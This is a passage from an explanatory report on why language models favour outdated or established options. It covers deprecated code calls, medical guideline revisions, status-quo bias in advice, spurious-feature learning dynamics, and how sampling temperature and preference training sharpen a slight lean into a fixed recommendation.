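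Old code stays in circulation because few programmers update it. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated calls. At that rate, 780 of every 1,000 such calls in public code would remain, and the replacement would need 560 uses in new code, on top of the 220 updated calls, to be equally common. Deprecated functions often still work, so the code a model learns from may contain no sign that a call is outdated. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) names the age of the training data as the main reason models recommend deprecated functions when safer alternatives exist.

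In code, a library's version number plays the same role as the date in the Vietnamese questions, but models often fail even when it is specified. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that leading models succeeded only 48% to 51% of the time on GitChameleon 2.0, a test in which each task requires a particular library version. These tasks are harder than choosing between two known answers because the model also has to write a working program. Code that calls a language model could go out of date in the same way, since companies often replace their models, but these tests covered only library functions.

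### Advice that favours what already exists

A bias towards the past could also affect advice that has no single correct answer. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested this with questions about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy, and published the results in *Environmental Research Communications* in October 2026. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), they put each of more than 7,500 questions to at least six of 11 models, for a total of nearly 55,000 prompts.

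The clearest result came from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), which presented policy dilemmas in two versions, one where the plan was new and one where it was already in place. In one dilemma, a political staffer asked whether to make wind turbines pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. A chatbot advised against it. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it. The study used 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. The six chatbots tested endorsed 70% of the plans when they were already in place and 34% when they were new.

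The two versions form a counterfactual pair, but which option is already in place can matter. Repealing a policy has costs of its own, so some preference for an existing plan can be good advice. The preference was large, however, and similar across companies. Only 6.2% of the variation in the answers came from which chatbot was responding.

The model might have favoured the existing policy without drawing on old training text, because the prompt specified which policy was in place. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes two other tendencies that could produce the same pattern. In moral dilemmas, models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and their answers changed depending on whether an option was worded as a "yes" or a "no". A model that leans towards "no" will reject both a new policy and the repeal of an old one. The turbine example can't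 distinguish this tendency from a preference for existing policy.

The results for cars fit the outdated-text explanation better. The models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where they sell very well, than to users in Canada. But in both countries the models recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them, and Wynes reports the same for almost every place tested. When a product's sales rise every year, text from several past years will make it look rarer than it now is. Sales are an imperfect benchmark, though, because what most buyers choose may not suit the person asking.

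The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in two other areas. About 40% of the recommended recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that models resist all change. Wynes also pointed out that favouring the established option might be good in other areas, such as proven medical advice.

### Changes in medical guidelines

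Established medical advice is a sensible default until a professional body revises it. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built TempoMed-Bench, a test of 721 multiple-choice questions based on successive versions of clinical guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible but wrong alternatives and "I don't know".

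GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15%, and either of the two other wrong treatments 3%. If its wrong answers had been random guesses, it would have picked those two together about twice as often as the outdated one. Its errors were therefore skewed toward outdated advice. One reason may be that the outdated advice was once correct and appears in real medical text, whereas the test's developers had a model write the other two wrong answers.

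The models were much worse at recalling old guidelines than current ones. When a question asked for the recommendation in an earlier guideline and gave its year, accuracy was only 25% to 54% of the accuracy on the current version. This suggests that outdated text does not always override current text in the models' answers.

The dates of the guidelines explain some of this. A "current" guideline in TempoMed-Bench is the latest in its series, and the oldest of these are from 2008, so some current recommendations have had well over a decade to accumulate text. Accuracy was also steadily lower for more recent current guidelines, without a sharp drop at the model's knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. If so, how often a recommendation appears matters more than its age, and models give the outdated recommendation mainly when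 the change is recent.

Two other studies fit that account. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) mainly examines how outdated documents in a prompt mislead models, but it also found that models were nearly perfect on medical reversals from years before their training and considerably worse on recent ones. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found that models' answers drew on outdated medical reviews, many of them a decade old, and suggests that models had learned the old findings more firmly because they were mentioned often.

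The models' answers in TempoMed-Bench also fluctuated irregularly between neighbouring years. Frequency in the training data can't fully explain this, because a model with one dominant answer per topic would have been consistent. The models seem to have learned many of the recommendations without reliably learning which years each applied to.

### When the new guideline is in the prompt

If missing knowledge were the whole problem, giving the model the new guideline would solve it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, using ChronoEvo, a collection of 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations. They gave the model either the old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline, the old recommendation alone, or no guideline text.

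For the first condition, they distinguished recognising a revision from fully incorporating it. Suppose a guideline used to recommend a drug for all adults and now recommends it only for adults over 65 with healthy kidneys. A model that restricts the drug to people over 65 but omits the kidney condition has recognised the revision without fully incorporating it. A separate measure recorded whether the advice was clinically correct. These are the results for seven of the 14 models, in percent:

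| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated | Gap between recognised and fully incorporated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 | 30.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8 | 78.0 | 58.2 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 91.9 | 80.7 | 57.7 | 34.2 |
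| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 | 20.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%. Larger models usually gave better answers, but they did not reliably have a smaller gap between recognising revisions and fully incorporating them. Increasing Qwen3 from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) narrowed the gap by only 1.5 points, which is within the range of chance, and the larger of the two Mistral models had the wider gap. Stronger models have still made some progress, since the three GPT-5.6 models had gaps of only 20 to 21 points, compared with 26 to 37 for the open models.

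GPT-5 extracted the revisions, checked them and graded the answers, so its errors could have affected the results. To check for this, two clinicians assessed 300 of Qwen3 4B's answers. They found that 92% recognised the revision and 52% fully incorporated it, a slightly wider gap than GPT-5 had found in the same answers. They judged 61 of the 144 answers that did not fully incorporate the revision to be clinically wrong, though an incomplete answer can still be safe.

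Qwen3 4B failed to fully incorporate 41.5% of the revisions, but only 5.9% of its answers retained outdated content. Many others left out a detail or condition, or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. Longer recommendations were harder to incorporate in full, which also suggests incomplete reading more than the influence of old training text. The outdated content itself may not have come from training, because the prompt contained the old recommendation.

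Outdated content appeared in 10.7% of answers when a guideline revision had changed the strength of a recommendation or the certainty of the evidence, compared with 3.0% when it had added a recommendation. A model may easily blend the old and new versions when the recommended treatment stays the same and only the confidence in it changes.

Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3 4B to put the updated evidence ahead of older guidance that conflicted with it. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that fully incorporated the new evidence rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be chance. They tried this on only one small model, so a stronger one might respond better.

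## Why training favours the easier, misleading feature

Training text usually contains the right clue alongside the misleading one. For example, reviews of a good moisturiser mention its ingredients as well as its famous brand. A model could learn to rely on the ingredients, but training often gives the brand more weight because models learn fastest from features that are easy to detect and usually right. Even a model with only two inputs behaves this way.

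### A model with two features

Suppose a model has to predict whether a product suits a buyer. The correct answer y is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The model receives two numbers:

core input = Bc · y

spurious input = Bs · a

The core input could summarise how well the ingredients match the buyer's skin, and it always has the same sign as the correct answer. The value a is +1 for a famous brand and −1 for an unknown one, and it equals y with probability p. Bc and Bs are the sizes of the two inputs, which stand for how easily the model can detect each feature. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and a positive total means yes:

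output = wc · Bc · y + ws · Bs · a.

Training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the error fastest, a method known as gradient descent. Let the error on an example be half the squared difference between the output and y. Since the output starts at zero, each example first changes a weight in proportion to y times the matching input. For the core weight this is always Bc, because y · y = 1. For the spurious weight it is +Bs when the brand agrees with the answer and −Bs when it does not, which averages to

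p · Bs − (1 − p) · Bs = Bs(2p − 1).

After one step of size s, the weights are therefore

wc = s · Bc and ws = s · Bs(2p − 1).

Now let Bc = 1, Bs = 2 and p = 0.9. The core weight is s and the spurious weight is 1.6s. The spurious weight has grown 1.6 times as fast, although the brand is wrong 10% of the time and the ingredients never are. Multiplying the output by y shows whether it points in the right direction:

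majority examples: s + 2 · 1.6s = +4.2s

minority examples: s − 2 · 1.6s = −2.2s

After one step, the model is right about every majority example and wrong about every minority example.

A larger input makes its weight grow faster and also makes that weight affect the output more. The model initially gets the minority examples wrong whenever Bs²(2p − 1) is greater than Bc², which with these sizes happens for any p above 0.625. At p = 0.7, the spurious weight grows more slowly than the core weight, but the output on minority examples is still −0.6s.

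Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved the same condition for very wide neural networks, assuming that separate parts of the network process the two features. At the start of training, the expected error decreases for majority examples and increases for minority ones. They also trained an image classifier on photographs of birds in which the background usually matched the type of bird. The classifier learned to use the background much faster than to use the bird.

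### Why longer training may not remove the shortcut

In the two-feature example, unlimited training removes the shortcut, because only a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0 give exactly the right output every time. The table shows how the weights change when the training steps are very small, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by their size. The outputs are again multiplied by y, so the target is 1 and a negative number is a wrong answer.

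| Time | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority output | Minority output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.82 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.91 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The initial learning is about 15 times as fast as the correction that follows. If a developer stopped training at time 1, the model would look nearly fully trained on 90% of the examples and be wrong on the rest.

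Correction can be even slower with cross-entropy, the error measure used to train language models, which is based on the probability the model gives to the right answer. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) explains that the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight may then shrink only as fast as 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the ratio at step 1,000 would not halve until step 1,000,000.

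Noise in the core feature can make the shortcut permanent. Suppose the description of the ingredients is vague, so that the core input includes random noise with a variance of 1, as large as the signal's. The weights with the lowest average error are then 0.26 for the core input and 0.29 for the brand. The average output on minority examples is −0.32, and further training will not change that. Relying on the brand reduces the average error because the brand supplies information that the noisy description lacks. A surname was useful for the same reason in the experiment with fictional people, when the model had no other information about them.

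Memorisation can also preserve a shortcut. A large model can learn the exact wording of a review that praises an unknown brand, and so predict it correctly without changing how it treats unknown brands in general. Once the model's error on that review is gone, the review no longer helps to correct the brand weight.

Developers often add a penalty for large weights, which usually improves accuracy on new data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) showed in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that linear regression with enough data and no penalty learned no spurious link on average, but adding the penalty introduced one. In the two-feature example, the brand input is twice the size of the core input, so the model can get the same effect from it with half the weight, and the penalty favours the smaller weight.

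They also proved that the penalty with the lowest error on new data of the same kind lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rising. A developer who adjusts the penalty for the best average accuracy will therefore end up with a model that still relies partly on the spurious feature.

### Simplicity bias

In the two-feature model, the spurious feature was easier to learn because its input was larger. In a neural network, a feature can also be easier to learn because the rule for using it is simpler. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn such features first and rely on them most.

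Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave the standard early demonstration that training favours simple features, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their example of telling swans from bears, colour is a simple rule that works except for polar bears, while shape is more complicated but almost always works. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two answers. A simple feature needs only one cut-off, whereas the correct answer might alternate several times along the range of a complex one.

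In one dataset, a simple feature gave the right answer 95% of the time, and each of several complex features gave it 100% of the time. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy, so they could learn them. When the simple feature was included, accuracy on new data fell to about 95%. Scrambling that feature reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of random guessing, which showed that the networks had not used the complex features at all.

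The researchers found the same pattern with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit, although one could identify the vehicle 95.4% of the time when trained on vehicles alone. Averaging several networks did not solve the problem, because each had learned the same shortcut. These experiments show how extreme the bias can be, but they don't measure its usual strength because they used small artificial tasks chosen to separate simple features from complex ones.

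Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when more data should overcome the bias. They treat learning as finding the shortest total description of the training data:

total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections the rule needs.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and the intended rule, which makes no mistakes, takes 1,000. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description once there are more than about 1,900 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the corrections take only 0.08 bits per example, and the intended rule gives the shorter total only after about 11,000 examples. A more reliable shortcut therefore continues to give the shorter total in much larger datasets.

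In this account, more data does not always help. A larger dataset can justify the extra description length needed to learn a complicated but unreliable feature of the setting where the data was collected, while a smaller dataset would not.

Language models also learn simple patterns first. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which a model's predictions first matched how common single words were, then how often pairs of words occurred together, then triples. This order held across model sizes and designs. A link between "running shoe" and a brand is close to a statistic about neighbouring words, while judging whether a shoe suits a heavy runner with a knee injury requires combining several facts. This is a reason to expect models to learn the brand link earlier, although the research did not test recommendations.

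Biderman and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on social bias in which classifiers exaggerated the bias in their data mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the correct answer, as we would expect from simplicity bias.

A language model may be able to predict a training example from many features, including a familiar phrase, the sentence pattern, the style or the topic. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) treats low error on an example as a sign that the model has found the easiest of these features. Low error alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the intended feature.

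### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias concerns which feature a model learns first. Gradient starvation helps explain why the model may then fail to learn the others. With cross-entropy and two possible answers, the amount an example changes a weight is proportional to

(1 − q) · input,

where q is the probability the model already gives to the right answer. At the start, q is 0.5 and so is the factor 1 − q. If the brand alone raises q to 0.98, the factor falls to 0.02, and the example teaches the model only a twenty-fifth as much about the ingredients as it did at first.

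The model still makes large errors on minority examples at this point, so it can learn about the ingredients from them if there are enough. But if they make up one example in 1,000, they add only about 0.001 to the average factor, so a few exceptions in a large dataset may have little effect on a shortcut.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces how much the fully trained model responds to the second. Using a linear approximation of a neural network, the paper proved that this happens when two features are linked and unequal in strength.

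The 2020 paper also describes a simple experiment in which a network had to separate two groups of points using their horizontal and vertical positions. At first no straight line could separate the groups, and the network used both positions. The researchers then moved the groups slightly apart, so that horizontal position alone was just enough to separate them. The network stopped using vertical position, even though its boundary then passed very close to the points. Training for longer or changing the optimizer did not make it use vertical position again. Ignoring a feature can help when that feature is unreliable, because it prevents the network from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

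The proof in LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, does not need the linear approximation. They studied a two-layer network trained to tell whether two inputs differed. Neither input was informative alone, so the network had to combine them. A third input matched the answer on all but the minority examples and could be used by itself. The suitability of a medicine can have the same structure, for example when the safety of a dose depends on both age and kidney function.

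The network learned the spurious input first, and the weight on that input grew exponentially. Once the network classified the majority examples with high confidence, learning slowed and the core feature remained suppressed. The proof covers an extreme case in which the share of minority examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Accuracy then approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even when there is enough data that the network would have learned the core feature without the spurious one.

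The outcome seems better when the share of minority examples stays constant. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network then eventually learns the core feature. But it also keeps the spurious one, and separate parts of the network end up handling each.

### The influence of the optimizer and model size

An optimizer is the procedure that turns the errors in each batch of examples into changes to the weights. The theory above mostly concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer. Language model developers have long used Adam, and some have recently adopted Muon, which trains faster. DeepSeek used Muon for its V4 model.

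In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found that SGD learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while Muon learns them all at about the same rate. Earlier papers had argued that Muon should therefore rely less on shortcuts. To test this, Dragutinović and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and added one bright pixel to each image, in a different position for each digit. A classifier could use either the shape of the digit or the position of the pixel. They then tested the classifiers on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in the wrong digit's position.

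At the pixel's original brightness, SGD did better than Muon. The SGD classifier relied on the digit alone for longer and still favoured it at the end of training, whereas the Muon classifier came to favour the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon did better. The pixel was now the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first, while Muon learned the digit alongside it.

Muon's faster learning was also a disadvantage in a task with no spurious feature. The task had several input and output formats, and SGD found the rule they shared and applied it to combinations it had never seen. A simplified version of Muon memorised the training combinations and failed on the others. All of these models were small, so the results do not show which optimizer gives better recommendations in a large language model, but they do contradict the idea that either one is always safer.

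The effect of model size is also mixed. Larger language models recovered the usual colours of objects despite misleading phrase counts, so size can help a model find evidence for the core feature. But Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias even in wide networks with ample capacity for the complex features. Bombari and Mondelli showed that, in one simplified kind of network, the number of parameters affects reliance on the shortcut in the same way as the penalty on large weights does. They also cite earlier work in which extra parameters increased that reliance even when developers gave minority examples more weight. A larger model is therefore more able to learn the right feature, but the training data and method still determine whether it does.

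### Shortcuts learned in fine-tuning

A pretrained language model already has many abilities when fine-tuning begins, so the easiest feature to learn may be the one it does not yet expect. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this idea to look for spurious traits. If T is the intended task and S is a trait that happens to accompany it, the error in fine-tuning is roughly

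−log p(T) − log p(S | T),

averaged over the examples. Suppose every answer in a fine-tuning set gives sound skincare advice and also mentions one little-known brand. If the pretrained model already gives sound advice with probability 0.9 but would mention the brand with probability 0.01, the brand contributes about 44 times as much error as the advice does. Fine-tuning will then mostly teach the model to mention the brand. The paper assumes that spurious traits are the surprising ones, which will not always be true. A famous brand, for example, is both a likely shortcut and something the model already expects.

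A single word can be enough to create a shortcut. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to sort texts into two classes using LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. They inserted a date into the training texts of one class only, so there were no minority examples pairing a date with the other class. When they put a date into all 25,000 test texts, the model assigned 98.7% of them to the class that had contained dates in training. When they linked the date to the other class instead, the figure was 98.0%. Using larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, or training for longer did not remove the effect.

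### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Sentence patterns are a less obvious spurious feature, because they run through a whole text and seem harmless. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sequence of word types, such as verb, adverb, verb. For countries, one sentence said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country.

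The researchers then tested the models in several ways. They kept the pattern but replaced words with their opposites, paraphrased the sentence in a new pattern, or asked for the fact using the pattern of a different subject, such as a question about a country in the pattern for film genres. These are the results for the versions of the models that could already follow instructions:

| Model size | Original sentence | Opposite meaning, same pattern | Paraphrase | Another subject's pattern |
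|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 84% | 40% |

Changing the meaning while keeping the pattern made almost no difference to accuracy, but using another subject's pattern lowered it by 41 to 54 percentage points. Larger models did much better with paraphrases, yet the largest did worst with another subject's pattern. Models without instruction training showed the same dependence on the pattern.

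The design of Shaib and colleagues' experiment probably exaggerates the problem. They deliberately wrote vague sentences that stated only that two things were related, so the sentence pattern was one of the few clues to which fact the model should supply, and relying on it was partly reasonable. The models also did not accept every sentence with the right pattern. When the researchers filled the pattern with random words, accuracy was only 13% to 24%.

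The researchers therefore also tested existing models on tasks from a public instruction dataset. When instructions containing synonyms followed the sentence pattern of another task, OLMo-2 7B's accuracy fell from 85% to 48% at judging the sentiment of tweets, and from 61% to 46% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on the second task fell only from 84% to 81%. Ordinary training data can therefore lead models to depend on sentence patterns, but the extent varies greatly with the model and the task. These models are now old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

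### Which feature a language model will follow

A 2026 experiment on feature strength tested whether researchers can predict which of two features a language model will learn. In one example, a model trained to separate Spanish computer code from English prose could succeed by recognising either the language or the presence of code. When the researchers then gave it Spanish prose and English code, for which the two rules give opposite answers, the model sorted the texts by language.

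The researchers repeated this with 37 features, including writing style, emotional tone, medical content, lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). They tested each of the 663 usable pairs of features in both possible combinations, for example Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

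They gave each feature one strength score, much like a chess rating, and predicted the result of a contest from the difference:

preference for A over B = strength of A − strength of B.

The preference is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. To test the scores, the researchers calculated them without one pair and then predicted that pair's result. They correctly predicted the winning feature in 92.4% of pairs after fine-tuning. The results were also consistent across features. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A beat C 98.4% of the time.

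Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers, were among the strongest features, and both are visible throughout a text. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. In one experiment, the first-person training texts were false and the impersonal ones were true. When the researchers then tested the model on an impersonal passage made up entirely of obvious falsehoods, it still classified the passage by grammatical person. To recognise a lie, a model has to compare a statement with facts it has learned, while the word "I" is in the text itself. A model trained on examples of honest advice could therefore learn the examples' tone more readily than their honesty.

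The researchers also trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activity without changing the model. The strength of a feature for a probe closely followed how much the feature changed that activity, much as the size of an input determined how fast its weight grew in the two-feature model. The scores predicted the winner in 96.5% of probe contests. For fine-tuning, the change in activity averaged over the passage was a weaker guide, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Measuring the change just before the model answered raised the correlation to 0.85.

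A single score cannot fully predict which feature a model will learn, because that also depends on how the features are paired. When the researchers trained the model on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones, it learned mood, but when they paired confidence with sadness, it learned confidence. The rankings still largely carried over to four other models, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. The researchers gave their overall account about an 80% chance of being right, and thought at least one of their many conclusions was probably wrong.

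The correlation was perfect in the main contests, which is rare in real data. When the researchers added counterexamples that followed the weaker feature, their number mattered more than their share of the training set. This is encouraging for large datasets, where even a small share can be many examples. In another test, the researchers added all the texts from one of the two missing combinations, such as English code. The model then handled the other combination correctly in 69% of cases, but it usually failed when one feature was much stronger than the other.

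Finally, the researchers tried naming the intended feature in the instructions during fine-tuning. Instead of asking the model to choose between category X and category Y, they might tell it to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and ignore everything else. This moved the model towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where it had previously favoured the other feature. In the small model, it worked less well for difficult features such as lying, but in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B it worked for those too. Naming the feature barely changed the probe results, which suggests that the instruction changed which information the model used for its answer more than how it represented the text.

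## How preference training and sampling turn a lean into a fixed choice

A shortcut can start as a slight lean, where a model gives one option a somewhat higher probability than the others. Sampling can turn this lean into the same recommendation nearly every time. Preference training can do the same by changing the probabilities before sampling.

### Temperature and greedy choice

Most software that runs a language model has a setting called temperature, written T. Before drawing the next piece of text, the software raises each option's probability *p* to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

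new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/T) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose a model gives brand A a 60% probability and brand B 40%. At a sampling temperature (T) of 1, the split stays the same. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the odds, so 1.5 to 1 becomes 2.25 to 1, or about 69% to 31%. As T approaches zero, the split approaches 100% to 0%, which is equivalent to always choosing the most likely option (greedy decoding).

A lean grows faster when the other options split the remaining probability. The last column uses the earlier example of a brand at 40% with four rivals at 15% each.

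| Temperature | Two brands at 60:40 | Leading brand among five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55:45 | 29% |
| 1 | 60:40 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69:31 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 88:12 | 97% |
| Greedy choice | 100:0 | 100% |

Temperature never changes which token (a word or part of a word) is most likely to come next, so at any single step it can strengthen a lean but not create one. It can change which full name is most likely to be produced, because the software chooses one token at a time. If two brands with a 30% chance each begin with the same token and a third brand has a 40% chance, greedy decoding picks the shared token first and never produces the third brand, even though it is the most likely of the three.

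### What preference training optimises

Preference training usually starts with raters who compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model turns their picks into a score *r* for each answer. In the standard version, the difference between two scores gives the probability that raters prefer the first answer:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

A difference of 1 corresponds to raters choosing the first answer 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π₀ is the original model and π the new one, the goal is to maximise

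average *r*(*y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL term is the average of log [π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] over the new model's answers, and it grows as the two models diverge. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes that divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. For one request, add a term λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero:

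*r*(*y*) − β(log [π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(*y*) gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

The new model therefore multiplies each of the original probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by *e*, or about 2.7, and an advantage of 0.3 multiplies them by about 20.

Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different language models. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the objective itself tends to favor concentrated output under common settings, such as a weak penalty. When two answers earn equal rewards, the formula leaves their original odds unchanged,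 so any existing lean remains.

Many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the raters' pairs without a separate reward model but aims at the same solution as training with one. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) used DPO to test what happens to a known lean among raters. They added a signature to each answer and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured certain kinds of first name. When two answers differed only in the name, these raters chose the answer with the favoured kind roughly 70% of the time.

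The two models Ferrara and colleagues tested began by using the different kinds of name about equally often. After DPO, they used the favoured kinds 96% to 99% of the time. The raters would pick one answer over another only 70% of the time, but the training objective converts that rate into a reward and pushes the model towards answers that earn more. With the study's β of 0.1, the optimal solution to that objective would use the favoured kinds more than 99.9% of the time. The models fell short of that, presumably because training ended before they reached it.

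### Raters who favour familiar text

A rater does not need to favour any particular brand for the same thing to happen. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, which they call typicality bias. They use the original model's own log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and write the reward as

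*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α · log π₀(*y*) + ε.

Here *r*_true is the real usefulness of the answer, α is the strength of the bias, and ε depends only on the request, so it cancels when two answers compete. Substituting this reward into the solution above gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · e^(α · log π₀(*y*)/β) · e^(*r*_true(*y*)/β) = π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) · e^(*r*_true(*y*)/β).

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then raises the model's old probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β, which is greater than 1 whenever α is positive. This has the same effect on whole answers as sampling them at a temperature of 1/γ, but the change is now built into the model. With γ = 5, a lean of 60:40 becomes about 88:12. If the software then samples at T = 0.5, the power doubles to 10 and the split becomes 98:2.

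Real differences in quality can still outweigh the bias. If brand B is better by a true reward of 0.3 and β is 0.1, its advantage of 20 to 1 more than cancels brand A's sharpened lead of 7.6 to 1, and the model recommends B 73% of the time. If B is better by only 0.1, the model still recommends A 74% of the time. The theory predicts that recommendations will be most concentrated when the options are about equally good. This fits the skincare experiment, where the real brands lost their dominance once the products differed in quality.

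To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model measuring typicality and 0.65 with another. An answer's odds of getting the higher rating rose 42% to 47% with an increase of one standard deviation in its relative typicality. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. One of those datasets used ratings from GPT-4 rather than from people.

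These estimates don't show how large the power γ is in practice. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives γ = 6.7, which would turn 60:40 into 94:6. But Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers that are all *n* tokens long, the measured bias implies

γ = 1 + α/(*n*β).

At one token this is 6.7, but at 100 tokens it is only 1.06, which would move 60:40 to about 61:39. The power of 5 is therefore an illustration. The measured bias might strongly affect one-word answers and barely affect long ones, unless the reward model learned to apply it specifically to the brand name. Some of the measured bias may also be a reasonable preference for clarity, since a typical answer may be clearer than a less typical one that is equally correct.

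Zhang and colleagues give an example of the narrow output that the theory is meant to explain. When they asked a model to name a US state, it answered California 95% of the time and Texas 4.8%. When they asked for states with their probabilities, the average answer closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. The model seems to have kept the wider distribution, even though it rarely drew on it when asked for a single state.

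Language models now often replace human raters, and the typicality account may not fully apply to them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training and had the model at each stage write short stories and judge which of two stories was better. The trained models wrote more predictable stories than the base models did, but no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by an estimated one percentage point or more. Because the study used only ten writing prompts, it can't rule out an increase of about five points on the most different pairs.

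One of the base models already leaned slightly towards predictable stories, so training a judge may preserve a typicality bias without adding to it. Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of the two stories.

### How much variety each training stage removes

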